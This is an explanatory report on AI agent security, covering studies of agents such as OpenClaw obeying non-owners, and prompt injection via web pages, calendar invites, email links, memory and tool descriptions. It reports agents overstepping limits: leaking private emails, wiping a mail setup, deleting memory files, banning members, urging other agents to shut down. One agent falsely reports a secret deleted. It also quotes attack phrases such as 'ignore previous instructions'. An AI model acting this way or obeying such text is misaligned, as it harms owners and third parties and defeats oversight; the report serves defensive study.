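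OpenClaw's developers reason that it is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, who wants it to get things done. Both protections can hinder this. The standard sandbox has no network access and can't change the system's files, so a command that needs to download something fails. Approval prompts interrupt the work, and Goel notes that people get tired of them. The developers also point to stricter defaults elsewhere. For example, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the agent takes part only in group chats that the owner has listed.

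These stricter defaults control who can talk to the agent, but do little to limit what it does after a mistake or after it reads something hostile. An agent that can send messages is allowed by default to send them to other conversations and other chat services, so something it learned in a private chat could end up in a different app. The project's policy on bug reports reflects the same view of trust. It usually closes reports that injected text made the agent act, unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. When the sandbox and the prompts are both off, such an attack has little left to get past.

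An agent can cause harm even when its owner is trusted. Krebs on Security recounts how Meta's director of AI safety watched an OpenClaw agent start mass-deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. A sandbox around the command line would probably not have saved the emails, because an agent that manages an inbox needs access to it. Requiring approval before each deletion might have saved them.

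Owners can also wrongly believe that a protection is in place. An owner can fill in all the settings for a sandbox and never switch it on, a mistake that the project's security audit checks for. The current version at least won't run a command if the owner has explicitly asked for a sandbox and none is available. The project also provides a command that shows where the agent's commands will actually run, which is a better guide than the configuration file.

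### The operator's instructions are settings too

Operators also configure an agent in plain language by writing a system prompt, the standing text that gives the agent its role and priorities. Users usually don't see this text, but rewording it can matter as much as changing the agent's permissions.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured this for an agent that decides by itself whether to follow the links in an email. The test set had 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic, though the phishing emails contained real malicious links. The phishing emails were the kind that criminals send to people, with no instructions aimed at an AI. Litvak ran every email through 11 models under 10 system prompts each, for a total of 220,000 decisions. For each email, the agent had to answer 1 to proceed or 0 to block.

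GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, and 97% when its prompt stressed efficiency. But it is a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and Litvak elsewhere describes the prompts behind such failure rates as "adversarially optimized", so the 97% is better read as a worst case than as the effect of ordinary careless wording. The low figure is also less impressive if the model achieved it by blocking legitimate mail. After penalising prompts for false alarms, Litvak considered only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and prompt attractive to deploy.

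More precise instructions helped at first. Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, and in the best result, the model caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. But the test set favored this rule, because the domains matched in 98.4% of its legitimate emails. Real companies often send links to other companies' sites, such as a shared document or a video call. On a separate set of 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, false alarms rose sharply.

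An attacker can satisfy a rule that the sender's and link's domains must match by registering one domain and using it for both. On 73 emails of this kind, the detection rate of prompts built around matching domains fell by up to half. Litvak examined the longer replies in which models explained why they had let such an email through, and 98% of those replies followed the rule, so the mistake lay in the operator's assumption that matching domains meant an email was safe. Some models that already did well with general safety instructions did worse with the narrow rule, by as much as 19 percentage points, apparently because they stopped weighing other signs.

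A prompt that warned models about this trick recovered some of the loss, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points on one model and 65 on another. An operator who changes models should therefore retest the prompt, as they would any other security setting. Litvak's agent could not check a domain's age or open a link safely, so a real email agent with those tools might do better.

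Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied loosely written instructions in a system with more tools. It built the same investment assistant with two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, using identical instructions, models and tools. In both versions, customers talk to one agent, which passes work to a news agent and a stock agent. Unit 42 ran nine attacks on both and found that most of the weaknesses didn't depend on the framework. Because the team built the assistants itself, the study doesn't show how many companies' systems have the same faults.

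Unit 42 also found that an attacker doesn't always need prompt injection. If the operator's instructions define the agent's job too loosely, an ordinary request may be enough. The news agent, for example, had a web-reading tool that could open any address the server could reach. The researchers asked for a "news" page that was really on a private server inside the network. The request needed no special wording to reach the news agent, because reading news sites was its job. Unit 42 still lists prompt injection among the threats in this attack, so the distinction between an injection and an ordinary request isn't sharp. The stock agent could run code in a container that shared a folder with the host machine. If an operator had left credentials in that folder, a customer could get the agent to find and reveal them.

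For eight of the nine attacks, Unit 42's advice includes stricter instructions that rule out requests beyond the agent's job. For the ninth, in which a customer changes a reference in a request and receives another customer's data, Unit 42 recommends only testing the tool for vulnerabilities. The tool itself has to check whose records it is returning, because no wording in the system prompt can reliably do that.

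## Orders from people with no authority over the agent

An agent in a shared chat channel sees a name attached to each message, but often has no reliable record of which senders may give it orders. A new human assistant soon learns who the boss is and can recognise her face and voice, whereas the agent has only the text in its context window, which may include a line naming its owner. Anyone in the channel can type an order, and unless other software filters the messages first, the model has to work out whether to follow it.

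The name on a message does not prove who sent it. On Discord, a chat service that many OpenClaw owners use, people choose their own display names and can copy someone else's. Discord also gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the name changes, so software can verify which account sent a message by checking the ID. OpenClaw has an option to match people by name on Discord, Slack, Google Chat and Microsoft Teams, and its documentation lists this option among its dangerous settings.

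Identifying the account that sent a message doesn't establish what that person may order. OpenClaw checks separately whether a sender may issue commands and whether the sender is the owner, and its developers have sometimes applied the wrong check. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an owner-only command that other approved senders could also reach. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) recorded a similar flaw that let an approved sender in a private chat access some of the owner's controls. Developers can fix such bugs by correcting the code, but it is harder to fix a model that accepts an order because it sounds reasonable.

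### Six agents, two models

Shapira and colleagues produced the most detailed record of how agents handle orders from people with no authority over them. They ran six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and was supposed to refer suspicious emails to its owner on Discord. Most of the twenty researchers who tested the agents were "non-owners", the paper's term for people with no administrative authority over an agent.

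Agents often did what non-owners asked. One researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to list, create and move files and to transfer data, without involving their owner. They complied with most of these requests, even ones that had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner.

A researcher accused the agent Ash of losing his emails and disrespecting his privacy, and said he was running out of time. He then asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day, supposedly to find his own more quickly. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents too, Ash gave him the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

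Jarvis managed a mailbox for a fictional owner. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in it. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the Social Security number, but when the non-owner asked for the emails themselves, it handed over everything unredacted. Jarvis had reacted to how sensitive the request sounded, but it should have refused both requests because the non-owner had no right to read the mailbox.

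### The agent that disabled its own email

Ash did its most conspicuous damage while trying to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep this confidential. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, but the researcher kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution.

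A confirmation step protects an agent's owner only if the agent asks the owner. Ash asked for confirmation before going ahead, but it asked the researcher, who approved. It then wiped the email set-up on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, Chris, later found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Another researcher got concessions from Ash by making it apologise. Ash had published a post that named six members of the lab without their consent. The researcher, who was one of the six, said that this violated his privacy and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory files, showed him what it had changed, and agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its entire main memory file. It then announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but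 kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. This ended when Chris told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it could remove anyone who wanted it to leave.

Shapira and colleagues trace these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with, and what it owes each of them. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". This explanation fits the cases well, although the researchers inferred it from the agents' behaviour and did not test it separately. Ash's prompt did name Chris as its owner, and Ash obeyed him at once when he stepped in, but it didn't check with him before acting on a non-owner's request.

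### A borrowed name

Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. One non-owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other people until Ash became suspicious and referred him to Chris. He then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused.

He then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same borrowed name. Ash's context there did not include the earlier conversation or its suspicions. Ash accepted him as Chris because of his name and writing style, although the ID that had exposed him before had not changed. It followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory, its character and its notes on tools, change its name, and give him administrative access.

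The researchers suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that every conversation includes it. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services may have no equivalent ID there. The check would also still depend on the model comparing the sender's ID with the owner's. Ordinary code that checks the ID before the message reaches the model would be more reliable, because it would run the check however the message was worded.

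Even an ID identifies only the account, not the person using it. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents called this social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving up access, and refused to cooperate. They were right, but they confirmed it by messaging Andy's Discord account, and the reply that he was still Andy could also have come from a thief who controlled the account.

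Shapira and colleagues therefore consider the agents' confidence unjustified. It still seems sensible for an agent to trust a familiar account over an email from an unfamiliar address. But an agent that does so can't detect when the account has been stolen, and an owner who has really lost their account needs another way to prove who they are.

### Instructions that spread

One non-owner, a researcher, found a way to keep giving Ash orders without impersonating anyone. He proposed that he and Ash write a "constitution" together, with rules for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it, so he could change Ash's rules whenever he liked. This is an indirect injection, because the orders reached Ash through a document it read.

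The researcher added his orders as "holidays", days on which the agents should behave in a particular way. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it emailed Flux to attempt this. The researcher also added a table of banned members with invented offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

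Ash refused the holiday instructions about half the time. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the document, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. An attacker who can retry freely may therefore succeed even against an agent whose refusal rate looks good in single-attempt tests.

Ash also shared the link with Jarvis and explained what the document was for, though neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. That gave the researcher a way to reach a second agent. The paper doesn't describe Jarvis carrying out the hidden orders, so it doesn't show an instruction spreading from agent to agent by itself.

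In a further test, after the two weeks were over, a researcher posed as Chris again and falsely told Ash that a named person was threatening him and others. Ash emailed the claim to its contacts as ordered, and within minutes members of the lab were asking about it. Ash also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Here the message spread mostly because a single agent had a long contact list and permission to use it.

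Warnings can spread in the same way. One researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Both then posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug pointed out that the researcher was probing their file systems and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it might not have carried over to the next conversation.

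### Attacks that failed

A researcher tried to start a chain reaction among agents by asking one to post a fake system update on Moltbook. The post contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning about data loss. The agent decoded the text, recognised its purpose and refused. The researcher tried more than 14 variations, and the agent complied with none of them. It refused the same orders when they arrived in an image, and it ignored fake configuration commands and tags that claimed special authority.

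Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher described this as a harmless technical challenge. Jarvis, which had handed over the bank account number, refused to change it in the stored emails. The researcher argued that since Jarvis could access the files, it must be meant to edit them, but Jarvis would use only the approved mail interface.

The requests in these failed attacks mostly resembled well-known abuse, such as forged emails and hidden code. Many of the successful ones looked like office work, such as listing emails or enforcing a list of bans. This suggests that the models had learned to recognise harmful content better than a requester's lack of authority. There were only a handful of cases, however, and the same agent sometimes refused a request and later gave in.

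The most serious breaches all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. The researchers didn't run the same attacks on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this doesn't show that Claude was safer, and the Claude agents did carry out many file requests from a non-owner.

### How much the unusual set-up matters

Shapira and colleagues treated one example as enough to prove that a failure can happen, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Apart from Ash's roughly fifty-fifty split on the holidays, readers can't tell how often a successful attack would work again. The successes came from researchers who were trying to cause trouble, and newer models may do better.

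The set-up also departed from OpenClaw's security advice. Under the default pairing rule in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the agent ignores private messages from an unknown person until the owner approves the sender. Under that rule, a stranger who used Chris's name in a private message would have received a pairing code instead of control of the agent.

But some of the attacks would still have been possible. The pairing rule covers only chat channels, and these agents read email through separate command-line programs, so a stranger's email could still have reached the model. The rule also doesn't limit what people can ask for once the owner has approved them, so a colleague approved for calendar questions could still ask for the mailbox.

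OpenClaw's remedy is to give groups that don't trust one another separate gateways and credentials. Separate conversations on one gateway offer weaker protection. OpenClaw's *Trust model* notes that, by default, agents on the same gateway can read and message one another's sessions, including transcripts of other users' conversations. Owners can restrict this access, but separation also has a drawback, since the false Chris deceived Ash in a channel where Ash could not see its earlier suspicions.

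The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a personal assistant that only its owner can message, but much stronger evidence about agents that teams share. OpenClaw's developers describe a private room in which any member can trigger the agent as a normal arrangement, provided that the owner trusts the members. They also agree with the researchers about what usually goes wrong, writing that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked" rather than clever exploits.

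### A link that gave orders in the user's name

In July 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed AgentForger, an attack on ChatGPT in which the instructions came from someone other than the logged-in user. Checking the sender's account would not have stopped it, because the account was genuine.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes an attack on Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents that can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and run on a schedule. An employee normally describes the agent in a chat with a builder, reviews the result, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. *AgentForger Part 1* found that the builder also accepted instructions contained in a web address. It submitted them as soon as the page loaded, without waiting for the user to read them, as if the user had typed them and pressed Enter.

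The attacker therefore only had to get an employee to click a link. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* shows the demonstration email, which advertised a time-saving agent template and had a button linking to a real ChatGPT address. The attack worked if the employee was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. No new consent screen appeared because the connection already existed.

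After the click, the builder worked through the attacker's instructions:

1. It created an agent from a ready-made "chief of staff" template and attached services that the employee had already connected.
2. It changed the approval settings. Actions such as sending email were set to "Always ask" by default, and the builder switched Outlook to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and gave it several hourly schedules, staggered so that it ran every five minutes.
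4. It started the agent in Preview Mode. Despite the name, this was no dry run, and the agent acted on the employee's real accounts under the new approval settings.

From then on, the attacker could send orders by email. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes how the agent checked the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. In the tests, it mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a list of employees and their pay, and retrieved a password from Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name with a link to a fake login page.

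Zenity Labs writes that the victim had no indication of any of this. That seems right for the scheduled runs, which didn't need an open browser tab. But the builder opened in the employee's browser after the click, so someone watching the page might have noticed an agent being built.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the fix removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions. Until then, every organisation that used Workspace Agents with connected services was exposed. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in dramatic findings, but OpenAI accepted the report within a day.

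Zenity Labs attributes the problem both to the automatic submission and to the builder letting the same instructions switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. Removing the web-address parameter blocks instructions sent through a link, but doesn't by itself limit what instructions can do if they reach the builder another way. A safer design would let the builder propose changes to the approval settings but require the user to confirm them on a separate screen that the model can't operate.

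## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other content

AgentForger depended on a flaw that made ChatGPT treat a stranger's words as if the user had typed them. Many attacks don't need such a flaw, because the model may follow instructions in outside text even when the software has correctly labelled it as such. The attacker only has to put the instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working.

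### One stream of text

When an agent summarises a web page, the harness puts the operator's instructions, the user's request and the page into the same context window. The model then predicts the next token from everything before it. It has no separate input for instructions, and no component that checks whether the author of a sentence had the right to give instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces indirect prompt injection to applications that combine the developer's instructions with other people's text and have no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

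Models learn to give the system prompt and the user priority over anything in a document, but how reliably they do this varies with the model, the wording and the surrounding text. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed planted instructions less often when they received a page with its markup (the code that marks headings, comments and so on) than when they received plain text. Markup gives the model clues about where a sentence came from, and a harness that strips it out to save space removes those clues.

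An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because the user may want some of them followed. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to install a project by following its README. If one of the steps in that file is to upload the user's passwords, the agent has to work out from the text alone that the user wanted the other steps but not this one.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

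Security engineers have seen a similar problem before with SQL, the language that many programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever name the visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as part of the command. The visitor may get the whole customer table this way.

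Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. This fixes the structure of the command, so the database treats anything the visitor types only as a name to search for, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack.

In December 2025, the technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whom the agency names only as David C, warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has an equivalent fix. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model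 that everything between them is data. But a language model only predicts the next token and, unlike a database engine, doesn't process instructions and data differently. It processes the markers and the explanation as more text, and nothing forces it to follow them.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, so they should limit the harm a successful attack can do and avoid using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

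The argument rules out a guarantee against injection, but it doesn't imply that injections usually succeed. People also take in orders and information through the same senses, and most office workers wouldn't obey a sentence hidden in a CV. A model could in principle become just as hard to fool while still only predicting tokens. In practice, an engineer can confirm by reading the code that a query is parameterised, but can only estimate a model's resistance to injection by attacking it, and the next attacker may try something new. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

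David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by building language models into most of their software first and dealing with prompt injection later. He says people first described SQL injection in the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and better defaults followed a decade of breaches.

### The 2023 demonstrations

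The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early research mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to make a chatbot break its rules or reveal its instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user writes the malicious text, and showed that it worked on a real product.

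That product was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put their instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a page's source that browsers don't display. They kept the pages on their own machines so that the public wouldn't come across them.

In one test, the comment instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather and mentioned being a journalist. The chatbot asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community, with the name spelled backwards in the link. The researchers' planted text had given only the goal, and the model came up with the pen name question and the online community itself to persuade the user.

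At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules. Greshake and colleagues found that the same kind of text worked when Bing Chat read it on a web page, so the protection applied only to text that users typed.

They also built their own test applications with mock tools. In one, an email instructed the model to look up the user's contacts and send them the same instructions, which other models might then read and repeat. In another, the model fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before answering each request. The researchers prepared all the content for these tests and reported examples rather than success rates. The models they tested are long out of date, so the results are little guide to how easily today's agents could be manipulated. But the channels the paper describes have hardly changed,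 and agents now have more tools.

### Where outside text gets in

A web page's author can hide instructions from visitors by shrinking the letters to nothing, matching their colour to the background or positioning them off the screen. The author can also put instructions in places that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (the technical lines that a server sends before the page). About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in such places. In the collection that Unit 42 analysed, however, the most common single method was to leave the instructions in plain view, for example in a footer that few people read.

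The most elaborate page that Unit 42 describes advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It targeted AI systems that check advertisements before publication. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, meant to make the checker approve the advert. Some were in several languages, and others were encoded and became readable only when a browser ran the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an ad checker in real use.

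Most of the instructions in the main web sample of Khodayari and colleagues came from the people running the site, but some were in job advertisements and user comments posted on other people's sites. Limiting an agent to reputable sites therefore still leaves it exposed to instructions that strangers post there. A planted instruction may also have a purpose other than attacking the user. Unit 42's list includes a personal site with hidden text that tells AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The site's owner, Bailey, had explained in a blog post that the idea was to raise costs for companies that copy the site's writing without consent.

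Email gives an attacker more control, because the attacker chooses the recipient. Most email programs display messages as HTML, so the same hiding techniques work. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text took over an email summariser. The summariser had no protections, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show how a commercial product would perform. If an agent handles incoming mail by itself, the attack can work without any request from the user.

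Support tickets are similar, since their purpose is to let customers and junior staff write to people with more access. Costello's attack on ServiceNow's agents started with a ticket. Ray Canzanese of the security company Netskope, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, also lists tickets among the outside data that put a business at risk. He considers customer service agents especially vulnerable because they process so much outside data.

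Attackers can hide instructions in a code repository's README files, documentation and comments. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a code comment to influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. This worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs, because Copilot selects which pieces of code the model sees. Coding agents that open files and run commands are more exposed. The Hacker News reports that the company Pillar Security found a critical flaw in Cursor, the product PocketOS was using. Injected text could make the agent change the settings of ordinary developer tools, using built-in commands that Cursor trusted automatically. A harmless-looking command that the user approved later could then run the attacker's code.

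Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts containing instructions meant to mislead the AI in its own detection systems. Like the ad for military glasses, these scripts targeted a model whose task requires it to read hostile material. Such a model can't avoid the attack by staying away from untrusted content.

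All this text reaches the model as tool results. An operator may have good reason to trust the tool, but that says nothing about the text it returns. Gmail's search tool can work perfectly and still deliver a message written by a criminal. (Tool descriptions also enter the context, but there the tool's own author is the one who might be hostile.)

Posts by other agents can also contain injected instructions. An agent that reads a post on Moltbook takes a stranger's text into its context window, as it would on any other website. But agents can write posts on Moltbook as well as read them, so one that obeys a planted instruction could repost it for others. OpenClaw also regularly prompts its agents to work through a checklist, so an owner who adds Moltbook to that list may have an agent reading strangers' posts while nobody is watching.

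There is less evidence that instructions spread this way. When a researcher in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues asked an agent to post disguised orders on Moltbook, the agent refused, so the orders never reached other agents. In the email test by Greshake and colleagues, a model did pass an injection on, but in a mock application that the researchers had built for the test. Instructions could clearly reach an agent through Moltbook, but how far they would spread is unknown.

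### Ten payloads on live websites

In April 2026 Forcepoint published examples of instructions it had found on ten public websites. Its systems had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes where each text was and what it told an AI reader to do.

| Where the text was | What it sought |
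|---|---|
| HTML comment | A secret API key, and silence about the page's code |
| Invisible block | A refusal to answer questions about the page, on supposed copyright grounds, with a poem about corn instead |
| HTML comment posing as a system message | A visit to the site's administration page |
| Tiny, nearly transparent text | A recommendation that users go to the author's site |
| Hidden paragraph in the footer | Credit for the author, a plug for consulting work, and repeated use of the word "cows" |
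| Visible text | Deletion of files, apparently backups |
| HTML comment | A $5,000 payment through PayPal |
| Text hidden with a standard web-design setting | Control over the AI's output, possibly as a test of which systems would obey |
| HTML comment with a supposed Anthropic control code | A generic refusal |
| Metadata | A donation through a payment link |

Sewani names no victim and no agent that obeyed, but presents all ten cases as proof that attackers are actively using the technique, and says that each ends with a real-world action. Some of the texts look more like jokes or protests than crimes. The demand for an API key comes with an order not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so that page may have been a puzzle.

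Google reached a more cautious conclusion from its own search of the public web. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files, which mostly seemed to come from individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks. Google's description fits most of Forcepoint's examples better than Sewani's does. The payment instruction is more serious, because an agent with access to a PayPal account could lose real money by following it. Unit 42 also found that instruction, both on the same site and on a second one with a similar name.

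Sewani also suggests that the shared wording across several sites is a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that a small number of templates accounted for most of the instructions in their data. But people also copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of who is behind the instructions.

These searches all look for well-known attack phrases, which a careful attacker has no reason to use. They would miss an instruction that reads like an ordinary request.

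### A calendar invitation that copied private meetings

An attack on Google's Gemini assistant used that kind of instruction. The security company Miggo disclosed it on 19 January 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported it the same day in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). To answer questions about a user's schedule, Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events in Google Calendar. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can write some of that text.

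Miggo created an event, invited the target and put a request in the description, written in plain English and in the first person, as if the user were asking for help with a routine chore. If the user ever asked about this event or any other, Gemini was to summarise all the meetings on a particular Saturday, create a new event with the summary in its description, and then tell the user that the time was free.

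Nothing happened until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer it, Gemini loaded the relevant events into its context window, which then contained both the details of the user's private meetings and the request planted in Miggo's event. Gemini followed the request. It summarized the day's meetings, used its calendar tool to save the summary in a new event called "free", and told the user that the slot was free.

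The user asked a routine question and saw a normal answer. According to Miggo, in many company calendars the attacker could also see the event Gemini had created, and could open it to read a summary of meetings the user had marked as private. Gemini had permission to read meetings and create events because its job includes both. The leak also depended on the company's sharing settings. If those settings had hidden the user's new events from colleagues and outsiders, the summary would have stayed in the user's own calendar.

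Miggo's claim that the attack worked without any direct user interaction is a slight overstatement, because the user had to ask the assistant about their schedule. But the assistant is meant to answer such questions, and advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped.

Google already knew that calendar invitations could carry instructions. In a study called *Invitation Is All You Need*, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair had attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, email subjects and the names of shared documents, as Constantinescu (2025) reported in *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*. By the time of Miggo's test, Google was using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but Miggo's text got past it.

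Miggo's explanation is that the text itself contained nothing suspicious. The same words would have been a slightly odd but legitimate request if the user had typed them into Gemini. They were harmful only because somebody else had written them. To catch this, a detector needs to check where the text came from and what the user had asked for, as well as the wording. The explanation is convincing, although Miggo doesn't say how many versions it tried or how often the attack worked. Google confirmed the findings and fixed the problem.

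### Instructions that outlast the conversation

The effect of an injection usually ends with the session, when the context window is cleared, but it can last longer if the agent has long-term memory. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save a false fact or an instruction, which the agent reads back in later conversations. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, told IT Pro that the agent may act on the saved information weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

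In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection can persist after an application is reset. They used a GPT-4 application that could save notes, and the injection made the model store part of the attack in its memory. After the reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. The model then read the note and followed the attacker's instructions again, which in this harmless test made it talk like a pirate.

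An instruction from a web page can be more persuasive once an agent has saved it to memory. The model has some reason to distrust the instruction when it appears among other people's text. Once saved, it sits among the user's real preferences, and the model can't tell them apart unless the software also records the source. The "constitution" that a researcher wrote with the agent Ash gave him even more flexibility than a saved note would, because he could keep editing it after Ash had saved the link.

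The best evidence of injected instructions outside research comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant something in an AI assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Developers offered free online tools for making these buttons and marketed them as a way to get AI to cite a website more often.

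These buttons work more like the AgentForger link than like Miggo's invitation, because the instruction arrives as the user's own request. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as a separate way to poison a memory, but the campaigns it found used links.

Microsoft found attempts to change assistants' later advice but didn't measure how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of poisoned advice is hypothetical. Still, the attempts show that ordinary companies will try this when it is cheap and looks like marketing.

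Criminals seem to be further behind. Kasabji says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. Microsoft's findings fit this, since all the prompts it traced came from legitimate businesses. But the findings could look the same if some attacks had gone unnoticed, which is possible because a poisoned memory leaves no malicious program running and may do nothing for weeks. Kasabji points out that testing an assistant in a single sitting reveals very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memories.

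## Malicious tools, skills and plugins

Operators can also install hostile instructions themselves, by adding a malicious tool server or skill. The model reads the text these contain, so an attacker who writes one doesn't have to plant anything in a web page or an inbox. Tool servers and skills can also contain ordinary malware, which works without deceiving the model.

### Orders in a tool description

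*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a developer of security software for agents, gave attacks through tool descriptions their usual name, tool poisoning. The company built a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third argument, a "sidenote". Its description contains instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer, put their contents in the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. One file holds the settings for the user's other tool servers, often including credentials, and the other is a private key for logging in to other machines.

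When the researchers tried this with the coding agent Cursor, it read the files and passed them to the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a simplified summary, and even its expanded view left out the key. The tool's code, as Invariant Labs printed it, only adds the two numbers, but an attacker who runs the server still gets the stolen files because they arrive with the request.

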